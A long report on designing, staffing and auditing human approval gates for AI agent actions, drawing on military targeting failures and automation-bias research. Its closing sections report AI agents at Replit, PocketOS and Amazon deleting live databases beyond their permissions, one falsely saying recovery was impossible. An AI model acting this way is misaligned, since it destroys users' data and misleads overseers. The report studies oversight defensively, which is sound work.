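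Logs showing when each reviewer opened and approved a file could largely settle how long reviewers spent on each one. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each proposal could approve 1,000 in under six hours. But more time would not have helped much if the reviewer still checked only the target's sex. That check might catch a woman wrongly marked as a militant, but not a male teacher or ambulance driver.

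### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The Somalia study, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, compared US strikes in the two years before and after Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
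| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, roughly 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from a rise of about a third in the death rate per strike.

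Other changes could explain both increases. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be hurt. The Nation's *Death From Above* reported that the military could now attack anyone it considered a member of the militant group Al Shabaab, whether or not that person threatened the United States, and that fewer agencies had to vet a strike. The military also moved approval further down the chain of command and used more private contractors.

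The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes both sets of rules. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven would be fairer, though the numbers would be small. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of the other changes. The figures also don't show whether reviewers had less time for each strike.

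A case from Syria shows how the two pressures can combine. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told NPR that he and two friends, who died, were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Software that spots more vehicles gives a commander more decisions to make, and some of them will come during a raid.

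### Experiments on trusting AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had ten seconds in some rounds and seven in others to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

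People changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, people who knew almost nothing about AI switched in about 20% of cases, those with some knowledge in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. This suggests a little familiarity with AI can make people trust it more than they should.

Switching isn't always a mistake, though. In the practice rounds, with no time limit, the average participant got only 2.65 out of 5 right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The seven-second rounds could also have harder pictures, so the experiment can't show how much harm the shorter time did by itself.

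Kahn and colleagues repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials analysed, compared with 9.0% for the public. Among trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

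Training may explain the difference, but the researchers tested the cadets three years later, when AI was more familiar. Both groups also failed to take correct advice in about 45% of trials, so reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good proposals. Each person made only ten decisions, so we can learn little from these results about someone who approves requests all day.

### Why reviewers miss rare problems

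Most proposals at a good approval gate are harmless. This makes the harmful ones harder to catch, because people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in pictures resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

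Professionals also miss more targets when the targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms showing known cancers into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they looked at the same images in a session where half the cases were cancer.

People may miss some targets because they respond too hastily, even though they saw them. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people had been pressing "no" out of habit, and that the effect largely disappeared when they could correct their last answer. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that people still missed many rare targets in harder searches. An approval gate could wait two minutes before carrying out an action so that the reviewer can take back a hasty approval, but this won't help someone who never saw the problem.

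Wolfe's group also found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses afterwards. A company could start each shift with ten old proposals, half of them harmful, and show the reviewer the right answers. Approving a payment differs from searching a picture, so the company should test whether the practice helps before making it compulsory.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

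Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests. People who click "approve" dozens of times a day may stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. The 93% figure doesn't prove that this happened, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. To measure fatigue, a company needs to know what share of harmful requests people approve and whether that share rises during the day.

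Many users stop reviewing requests one by one. In February, Anthropic reported that new users let the agent run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching its work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This can work well for code that is easy to undo, but not for a payment that goes through before anyone can stop it.

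Removing needless requests frees more of reviewers' attention than telling them to concentrate. Anthropic said in 2025 that restricting the files and network connections its agent could reach had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. The agent could act freely within those limits, so people had fewer actions to approve. A company should make such changes before it calculates how many reviewers it needs.

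### Calculating how many reviewers a gate needs

The number of reviewers on duty should be at least:

reviewers = (proposals per hour × reviews per proposal × minutes per review) ÷ (60 × share of time spent reviewing)

Suppose a company's agents propose 30 first payments to new accounts in the busiest hour. Two people must check each payment, which takes each of them nine minutes. If reviewers spend three-quarters of their time on checks, the company needs (30 × 2 × 9) ÷ (60 × 0.75), or 12 reviewers. The remaining quarter covers breaks, questions and cases that take longer than expected. If the company staffed for the average hour instead, reviewers would be most rushed when the most money is moving.

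The company should base the nine minutes on how long each step of the review takes. It might take two minutes to compare the invoice with the contract, four to phone the supplier, two to read any objections and one to write a decision. The company can time experienced staff on cases with known errors and see how long they need to find most of the errors. If it uses the current average review time instead, it may keep a pace that is already too fast.

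At nine minutes each, a reviewer can complete five reviews an hour, so the gate should cap each person at five approvals an hour. In the military example, 20 reviewers could do 100 reviews an hour. At three reviews per proposal, they could review about 33 proposals an hour, or 800 of the 1,000 submitted each day, and the other 200 would have to wait. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 25 people on duty at all times, or at least 75 people working eight-hour shifts.

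The gate can also block an approval that comes too soon. A reviewer can open the file and do something else until the timer runs out, so the software should also require evidence of the work, such as the account number the supplier gave by phone. Rejections need no minimum time, because a reviewer who spots a false invoice after ten seconds should be able to stop it.

Reviewers need breaks as well as a cap. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth imitated radar work by having people watch a pointer on a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Approving payments is less monotonous, but a company could still have people switch tasks every hour and check whether their reviews get worse late in a shift.

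### Deciding what waits

When reviewers reach the cap, the gate should hold the remaining proposals, not shorten the reviews. The company should decide beforehand which ones go first:

| Proposal | When the queue is full |
|---|---|
| Stop a payment that looks fraudulent | The agent places a temporary hold; a person reviews it first |
| Pay a supplier who will halt deliveries today | Next in the queue |
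| Pay an invoice due next week | Waits until tomorrow |
| Delete old customer records | Waits until the queue is clear |

The order of review depends on how much harm a delay would do, so a very dangerous action may go to the back of the queue if waiting does no harm. An agent shouldn't set the priority of its own proposals, since it could mark them all as urgent. If the facts behind a proposal go out of date while it waits, it needs a fresh check before approval.

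An AI agent can also produce proposals faster than any company can hire people to review them. Once the queue holds more than a day's work, the software should stop the agent from adding routine proposals. Otherwise managers will face a backlog of thousands of proposals and pressure to approve them in bulk. If the queue reaches that limit every week, the company needs to hire more reviewers or give the agent a smaller role.

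### When slow review does harm

Delaying a decision can also do harm. In May 1987, a year before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then made it clearer that captains could fire before an attacker did. If the aircraft approaching the Vincennes had been an F-14 on an attack run, another minute of checking could have led to deaths on board. Outside war, a slow review can leave a patient without medicine or give a thief time to empty an account.

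A company can compare what a longer review costs with what it saves. Suppose one proposal in 500 is harmful and costs $50,000 if approved. If a nine-minute review misses 10% of harmful proposals and a three-minute review misses 30%, the longer review saves an average of $20 per proposal (0.2 × 1/500 × $50,000). The extra six minutes cost $6 if the reviewer is paid $60 an hour, so the longer review is worth it if the delay costs less than the remaining $14. That is likely for an invoice due next week, but unlikely for a payment that keeps a hospital's oxygen supply running.

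For the hospital payment, the company could keep a reviewer on call with no other duties, or let the agent pay for one day's oxygen while someone checks the rest. Cutting every review to three minutes would speed up that payment, but it would also rush the hundreds of invoices that could wait.

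## Auditing an approval process

A company has to know how many harmful proposals a three-minute review and a nine-minute review each let through before it can compare them, and few companies know this. Armed forces learn about their approval chains mostly from inquiries after a mistaken strike. How much they learn depends on who runs the inquiry and who is allowed to read its findings.

### Commands that investigate themselves

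When someone reports that a US strike killed civilians, the command responsible usually makes the first assessment itself. The New York Times sued to obtain these assessments, and in December 2021 it published Azmat Khan's study of about 1,300 of them from the air war against the Islamic State. Investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. None of the files included a finding of wrongdoing or a record of disciplinary action.

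The military listed misidentification, or mistaking civilians for fighters, as a cause in 4% of the cases in its files. At the sites the newspaper visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Reporters couldn't visit a random sample of sites, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But an assessor who only replays the strike video will tend to see what the crew saw, and the video won't show a family inside a house.

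Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told ProPublica that every command's "initial gut response" is to deny that it killed civilians. ProPublica also cites a study of the fighting in Raqqa by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the Pentagon. The study found that military leaders too often "waved off" reports of casualties.

Even when an investigator comes from outside the command, the public may have little to check. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon classified the report by Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, and released only a one-page summary. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* contrasts this with the Kunduz hospital strike, for which the Pentagon published about 120 partly redacted pages and hundreds of pages of supporting documents. Outsiders could use the Kunduz file to follow the crew's mistakes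 minute by minute.

The article also calls the choice of Said a blunder, because the Air Force plays a key role in drone warfare. Said thought he was independent because he was "nowhere close to this strike". The article suggests using a respected civilian instead, or a court of inquiry, a panel of several members. The military convened one in 2001 after a US submarine sank a Japanese training ship, and it did most of its work in public. The writer had advised MSF after Kunduz and so had taken a side in that case, but anyone can compare what the Pentagon published about the two strikes.

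### The delayed inquiry into Minab

The US military normally reviews a notable strike in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit its target and what damage it did. In the third, analysts go through all the imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. After US missiles hit the school in Minab because of an outdated target file, the first two stages took a week. Cohen reported for CNN that nobody had ordered the third by early July, which his sources called unprecedented for a notable strike.

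A US official gave Cohen another explanation, saying the mistake was so serious that an independent inquiry had to replace the third stage and that the two could not run together. One of Cohen's sources said they could have run together. The official had a point about independence, since the Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out the third stage and the wrong label came from its database. But the outside general in charge of the inquiry submitted findings in April, and Central Command was still holding them in July. The official said the command needed to look further because the failures went back years.

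Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the interviews with the people involved, although other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used the information. People about to make the same decision need an audit's findings first, even if the final report takes months.

Cohen's sources thought the Pentagon also feared unwelcome findings. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency's third-stage review of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had destroyed Iran's capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

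On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the Minab report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays the story, says that the report had been almost finished for months and that it blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI. The last finding could help settle the argument about AI's part in the strike, but without the report, outsiders can't tell whether "overreliance" means that software chose the target or that people trusted what they saw on a screen.

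Crust News reports that a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" in September to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the State Department said the mission's report was not credible. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) reports that a draft Senate bill would have restricted three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget to obtain details of the strike. Senator Kaine's office asked in a letter what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a concern about a target, and what procedures exist for reviewing the target afterwards. Both are good opening questions for anyone auditing an approval process for AI actions.

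### The civilian harm programme and its cuts

The Kabul strike and Khan's articles pushed the Pentagon to adopt a plan in August 2022 for preventing and responding to civilian harm. The plan listed 133 actions to complete by September 2025. About 200 people worked on it, including roughly 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. They were to map where civilians were before an attack, assess reports of harm afterwards, and put the lessons into training. According to Bryant, the head of the Joint Special Operations Command ordered reviews of past mistaken strikes and used them to change procedures.

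By early 2025 the Army had reopened a school for red teams and was developing a database of civilian harm, which was on track to enter use that October. In February, senior officials proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. Hegseth announced no decision, but the Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors, and many of the staff left. Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90% of the programme was gone. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command refilled a few posts for the war with Iran.

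In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the deadline. As a result, the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian casualties, which federal law requires it to have. That wording is weaker than a finding that the department broke the law, but Just Security reads the report as showing that it did. A former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the department did comply with the law on the center because the center still had full-time staff, and he saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance.

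Some of the problems predated the cuts. The committee in charge took until December 2024 to specify which offices were responsible for which actions, and it tracked progress through self-reports that one official called incomplete and inaccurate. Officials refused to let the inspector general's staff see the tracking tool or observe a meeting. The Joint Staff said it had verified what the commands reported, but the auditors couldn't confirm that without the tool.

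The Pentagon also had no agreed way to tell whether the programme worked. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office found that some officials didn't know what would count as an improvement. It recommended setting goals and measures for the plan's effects, and the Pentagon disagreed. The 2026 evaluation mostly checked whether the Pentagon had completed the plan's actions rather than whether fewer civilians died. Former officials told ProPublica that the programme would almost certainly have saved lives. They may be right, but many were defending their own work, and nobody set up a comparison that could test the claim. An auditor of an AI approval gate would repeat the mistake by confirming that every payment has two signatures without checking whether the signers catch problems.

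On the day the inspector general's findings came out, the US commander of the Iran war said he had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept pointed out that the abandoned database could have helped. It also reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democratic lawmakers told Hegseth in a July letter that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply with the law. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon was developing an AI assistant to speed up harm assessments, but faster assessments can't replace site visits.

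### What investigations of failures leave out

Said warned reporters repeatedly against generalising from the Kabul strike. He called it "very unique", because the team had only about eight hours and expected an attack on the airport. Just Security replied that the team had relied on methods the military had refined over many years, and asked why something as basic as a red team wasn't already in place.

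Both arguments are partly right. A single strike can't show how often teams misread drone video, since nobody knows how many innocent drivers other teams watched and left alone. But it can reveal a missing safeguard, such as a red team, that the strike cell also lacks when nothing goes wrong.

A larger set of cases gives a better idea of which errors are common. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian harm for the US military, examined more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan and traced about half to misidentification. Better estimates of the danger to bystanders would not have prevented those, because such estimates assume the target is the right one. Lewis's figure is far above the 4% in the Islamic State files. The wars and the definitions differed, but part of the gap may come from how hard investigators looked. The Afghan figure is a reason to audit an AI gate's check that a payment is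 going to the right account at least as thoroughly as its check on the payment's size.

When an auditor studies only failures, even 2,000 of them, it is hard to separate the causes from reviewers' ordinary habits. Suppose a company finds that reviewers skipped the phone call to the supplier in 18 of 20 fraudulent payments. If they also skipped it for 90% of honest payments, fraud was just as common with the call as without it, and the call may be useless. If they skipped it for only 30% of honest payments, the call probably helps. The auditor can find out only by sampling ordinary approvals as well as failures.

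Investigators don't see all the failures, either. Just Security raises the question of what would have happened after the Kabul strike without unusually detailed newspaper coverage, which strikes in remote parts of Somalia or Yemen rarely get. Similarly, a company may never hear about a small overcharge to thousands of customers, though it will hear quickly about a missing payment to a large supplier.

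Knowing how a case ended also changes how people judge it. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in a set of cases. Changing a patient's injury from temporary to permanent, with every other detail the same, lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. Likewise, someone who knows that children died can see a child on the Kabul video much more easily. An auditor can reduce this effect by mixing the files of harmful and harmless actions, removing the outcomes, and having a colleague judge which actions should have gone ahead.

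Correct refusals hardly appear in the strike record. If a commander turns down a strike on what would have proved to be a wedding, nobody opens an inquiry. The record can therefore show how approval fails, but not what share of bad proposals it stops. An approval gate for AI actions can keep a more complete record because its software can log every proposal, including those that were not approved.

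### What to log and measure

For each proposal, the log should keep the screen exactly as each reviewer saw it, which records they opened and when, and what they decided and why. It should also keep any objections, any overridden warnings, what the software then did, and what happened as a result. The log should include proposals that a reviewer rejected or that expired in the queue. Neither the agent nor the reviewers should be able to edit the log.

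An auditor can then look for patterns, though most have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| Measure | Worrying sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | A reviewer rejects none of 500 proposals | The proposals were all good |
| Override rate | One team overrides three times as many warnings as the others | The warnings suit that team's work badly |
| Review time | Approvals come faster than anyone could read the file | The reviewer read it before the timer started |
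| Time of day | Rejections fall towards the end of each shift | Riskier proposals arrive in the morning |

Managers shouldn't turn these measures into targets. If they tell reviewers to reject 5% of proposals, reviewers will find 5% to reject, and the auditor will no longer learn anything from the figure.

The auditor has to redo some decisions to find out whether they were right. Each month the auditor could draw a random sample of approved actions, with extra from the most dangerous category, and check the facts against outside sources. A smaller sample of rejections would show whether reviewers are blocking good proposals. The auditor should draw the samples, because a team that picks its own will tend to pick its best work.

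Sampling approved actions can easily miss a bad review process when harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents make 10,000 proposals in a year, 20 of them harmful, and reviewers approve six of the 20. Reviewers have then missed 30% of the harmful actions, but only about 0.06% of the approved actions are harmful. An auditor who checks 300 approvals has about an 83% chance of finding none of the six.

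Near misses give the auditor more cases to study before any harm occurs. If one reviewer approves a payment to a thief and the second reviewer stops it, the company loses no money and learns that the first check failed. The auditor should record how many checks the proposal had already passed and whether anything except luck would have stopped it. People will report near misses only if it is safe to. American pilots send such reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A company could have its auditor receive reports in confidence and keep them out of performance reviews.

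### Planting harmful proposals

A seeded test measures the miss rate directly because the auditor knows which proposals are harmful. Airports have used such tests for years. Software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's real bag, checks whether the screener flags it, and then reveals that it was a test. This gives the screener feedback, and the extra targets counteract the tendency to stop noticing rare ones.

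Those pictures test only the person at the X-ray screen. Undercover testers test the whole checkpoint, and the results can be much worse. ABC News reported in 2015 that testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Scores from the X-ray screen could not have revealed this failure, because it happened in the search after the alarm.

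Frequent testing may improve performance. USA Today reported in 2007 that screeners missed about 75% of simulated bombs in tests at Los Angeles, 60% at Chicago O'Hare and 20% at San Francisco, where a private contractor tested its staff often. We can't conclude from three airports with different employers that the testing made the difference, but a gap that large is a good reason to try frequent testing.

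An auditor of an approval process for AI actions should test individual reviewers and also the whole chain, from the agent's proposal to the step just before the action. The auditor can model the test cases on failures in past strikes, using, for example, a fact that is years out of date, a description that fits two different databases, or an objection that a summary leaves out. Some of the errors should be hard to spot, because a test with only obvious errors will make the process look more reliable than it is.

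A planted action must never be carried out. The software can give each planted action a hidden mark that only the final step can read, and that step blocks any action with the mark. In case the block fails, a planted invoice should name an account the company owns, and a planted deletion should name a disposable copy. The auditor should try the block on a harmless action before the test and stay on duty throughout it.

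Reviewers should know that tests happen but not which proposals are tests. They should learn the result while they still remember their reasoning. If the company punishes reviewers for each miss, they may protect themselves by rejecting everything unusual, so the auditor should also count how many good proposals they refuse. An AI reviewer can take thousands of tests on a separate computer, but it may act differently if the tests look artificial, so some tests should go through the live queue.

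### How many tests are enough

Suppose reviewers catch all 100 harmful proposals planted in a test. If their real miss rate were 3%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the real rate is probably below 3%. But the test can't establish that it is much lower, because reviewers who miss 1% of harmful proposals would still get a perfect score 37% of the time.

In general, if there are no misses in *n* tests, the miss rate is probably below about 3/*n*, where "probably" means with 95% confidence:

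| Tests with no misses | Miss rate probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss raises the number of tests needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% from 3,000 to about 4,700. If the company plants ten tests a week, even 3,000 would take almost six years, and by then the reviewers, the software and the agent would all have changed.

The company has to test two reviewers together, because testing them separately doesn't show how often both miss the same case. If each catches all 100 test cases, multiplying the 3% upper limits on their miss rates puts the pair's miss rate below 0.09% only if their misses are independent.

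The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the harmful proposals that will arrive. An AI reviewer could get through 3,000 tests in an afternoon, but a company would learn little from 3,000 versions of one false invoice about how the reviewer would handle a mistaken deletion. A company will rarely be able to show that its human reviewers have a miss rate as low as 0.1%. If a mistake would be bad enough to require a rate that low, the company needs other protection against it, such as a limit on how much the agent can pay or delete in a day.

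### Who should audit and what should stop the gate

The auditor should not run the approval process, belong to a team that wants its actions approved, or report to the manager responsible for either. A company could use an internal audit department or an outside firm that reports to the board. A small company could exchange auditors with another one. The audit team needs people who understand the actions under review, since an accountant may not notice that a database command is dangerous.

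A formally independent auditor can quickly lose its independence. The Pentagon's inspector general began the evaluation of the civilian harm programme on the office's own initiative in late 2024. Just Security recounts that the inspector general was then suddenly dismissed, and that the successor's past ties to the Trump administration raised doubts about the office's independence. In a company, only the board should be able to remove the auditor, and it should record its reasons.

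The auditor also needs a written right to read the logs, attend the meetings and plant tests without warning. If a manager refuses access, the auditor should report the gate as failing, because nobody can confirm that it works. Urgent findings should reach the people operating the gate within a day and the board within a week. The gate's owner should answer each recommendation by a fixed date, and the board should rule on any the owner rejects. Both of the inspector general's recommendations to the Pentagon were still unresolved when the report came out.

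The company should decide before the first test which results will suspend the gate. While the gate is suspended, the agent cannot take that kind of action, and staff do the work by hand or postpone it. Suspension must not allow actions to go ahead without approval.

For severe and irreversible actions, the company should suspend the gate if even one planted proposal gets through the whole chain, a stop control fails its rehearsal, or a log has missing entries. For less dangerous actions, it can allow for chance. If it tolerates a miss rate of 5%, it might suspend the gate after ten or more misses in 100 tests. Reviewers with a true miss rate of 5% would trigger a suspension only about 3% of the time, while reviewers with a true miss rate of 15% would trigger one about 94% of the time.

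If an action causes real harm, the company should also suspend that type of action at once. The auditor should save the logs before anyone can add to them and begin a review within a day. The gate can reopen when the company has found the cause, corrected it and passed a new set of tests. The board, not the gate's owner, should give permission. If suppliers would go unpaid in the meantime, the company needs enough trained staff to pay them by hand. Without that staff, managers will be under pressure to find a reason the failed test didn't count.

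## A worked example and the limits of the comparison

Suppose a group of five hospitals uses an AI agent to run its computer systems. In March the agent finds a database of heart patients that nobody seems to use, and proposes to delete it. The clinic that created the database closed in 2023, and storage costs $400 a month.

### The proposal form

The agent fills in some fields of the form, and the gate's software fills in the rest from original records:

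| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Permanently delete database HC-417 | Agent |
| Reason | Clinic closed; saves $400 a month | Agent |
| Assumption | The new records system has every patient | Agent |
| Contents | Records of 61,000 patients | Database |
| Last staff login | 14 months ago | Connection log |
| Owner | The closed clinic, last confirmed three years ago | Inventory |
| How to undo it | Restore last night's backup, which nobody has tested | Backup system |

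*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that agents typically act without recording what they didn't know or what they assumed instead. Here the assumption has its own field, so a reviewer can check it. The last field is based on an idea in *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system that works out how to reverse an action and shows the steps before anyone approves the action.

Because the proposal would delete patient records, the software assigns it to level 3, the highest. The owner's entry has expired, so the gate blocks the proposal until a clerk phones the head of cardiology, who took over the clinic's patients. She confirms that her department no longer uses the database.

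The agent's assumption comes from a two-year-old project report that described the move to the new system as complete. Old documents have caused trouble for real agents too. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website crashed because of "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent took from an old wiki. Amazon replied that only one of its recent incidents involved AI tools, and blamed that one on an engineering team's error.

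### Two reviews and an objection

A database engineer is asked, "Does anything still connect to HC-417?" She checks the network traffic records, finds no connections in the past year, and approves.

The medical records manager, who reports to a different boss, has to check whether the new system holds every patient. He looks up 300 names drawn at random from old billing records. If 1% of the patients were missing, a sample that size would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Four of the 300 are missing, and all four have pacemakers.

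A missing patient is one of the conditions that cancel a deletion, so the software stops the proposal. The manager writes the case against it: "The move seems to have skipped patients with implanted devices. If a manufacturer recalls a pacemaker, we won't know whom to phone." Engineers find the fault in the transfer program and copy 812 missing records.

In April the agent proposes the deletion again. The same reviewers receive it with the earlier refusal attached, and the manager looks up 300 of the 812 patients and finds all 300. The medical director, who approves last, has to answer his objection in writing, and she cites the repair and the new sample.

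### The approval and the 13-month wait

The director's approval covers one database, identified by its number, between 1 and 5 a.m. on one Saturday. It allows the software to close the database to users, but deleting anything will need another approval. Before the database closes, engineers restore the backup on a spare machine and open some of the records, because an untested backup may not work.

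The group then waits 13 months, because a one-month wait would reveal a monthly use of the database but not a yearly one. The wait costs $5,200 in storage. If losing the data would cost $2 million, the wait is worth it when it has more than about a 0.26% chance of preventing the loss (5,200 ÷ 2,000,000).

The log records how it goes:

| Date | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Agent proposes deletion; software assigns level 3 and blocks it because the owner's entry has expired |
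| 5 March | Engineer approves; records manager objects, 4 of 300 patients missing; software cancels the proposal |
| 9 April | Engineers copy 812 records |
| 14 April | Agent proposes again; engineer and manager approve; director answers the objection and approves closure |
| 18 April, 1:12 a.m. | Software confirms the identification number and closes HC-417 |
| 11 January | Researcher reports that her study has stopped working; duty engineer reopens HC-417 in nine minutes |

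The researcher studies heart patients every two years, and she was the one who logged in 14 months before the first proposal. The form showed that login, but the engineer checked only the past year and never asked whose it was. Her call cancels the approval. The group moves her data to the new system and starts the 13 months again.

### How often a harmful action would get through

Suppose the group's agents make 1,000 proposals a day. The software lets 950 run without review, sends 45 to one reviewer and puts five through the full chain, which adds up to 1,825 full-chain reviews a year. If one in 200 of the proposals sent through the full chain is harmful, the chain receives about nine harmful proposals a year.

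The chain has three reviewers, counting the director. At the 2.05% miss rate calculated earlier for three reviewers who each miss 10% and share a fifth of their misses, one harmful proposal gets through about every five years. If the reviewers were independent, the miss rate would be 0.1%, and one would get through about every 110 years. The second figure is too optimistic because the director reads the other reviewers' answers before she decides.

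An average of one in five years doesn't promise five quiet years. At that rate, the chance of at least one harmful approval is about 17% in the first year and 85% within ten years. The average also depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed, starting from a 2.05% miss rate | One harmful action gets through |
|---|---|
| None | Every 5 years |
| One in 50 proposals is harmful, instead of one in 200 | Every 16 months |
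| Rushed reviewers each miss 30%, with a fifth of misses shared | Every 18 months |
| Agents send the chain ten times as many proposals | Every 6 months |
| The waiting period catches nine in ten approved mistakes | Every 53 years |

The waiting period helps far more than a fourth reviewer would. Seeded tests can measure the miss rates, but only audits of real proposals can measure what share of them are harmful.

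The 950 proposals that nobody reviews may be the larger danger. They add up to almost 347,000 a year. If one in a million of them is a severe action that the software misclassified, one will run without review about every three years, more often than one gets through the full chain. The group should audit how the software sorts proposals before it adds a fourth reviewer.

### The Replit deletion

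In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database despite the freeze and its instructions not to proceed without human approval.

SaaStr said the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent also wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that says it covers database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

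Assigning the deletion to a level that requires approval would have caught this, if software had enforced the requirement. The freeze and the warnings were only text instructions to the agent. Comparing identification numbers before the deletion would not have helped, because the test version and the live app shared one database. Lemkin hadn't realised this. Replit's chief executive announced separate databases within days. According to its current documentation, changes made during development don't directly modify a published app's live data.

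### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent ran into a login problem in a test system in April 2026. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the live data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

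The agent used an access key from an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too, because they were in the same volume. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system.

The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Crane first restored a three-month-old copy. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

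A waiting period would have caught this mistake. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48 hours for both methods. Checking the volume's ID against a list of live systems would also have caught it. An approval screen in the coding tool might not have, because the agent sent its command straight to the hosting company. The hospital group should therefore make sure that only the gate's software holds a key that can delete patient data.

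### The dispute over Amazon's outage

A case at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 is less clear. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that engineers let the company's agent, Kiro, make certain changes. The agent chose to delete a working environment and rebuild it, which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Such changes normally require a second person's approval, but these engineers didn't need it.

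Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service for tracking cloud costs in one region. Afterwards, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which was sensible on either account because a colleague could have asked what would stop working while the environment was gone.

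### What a company can undo and a commander can't

Armed forces can rehearse some strikes and postpone others, but they can't reverse any. The hospital group could test its backup, close the database for months and reopen it in nine minutes. A company that can test and reverse an action like this can tolerate a higher miss rate than a commander can.

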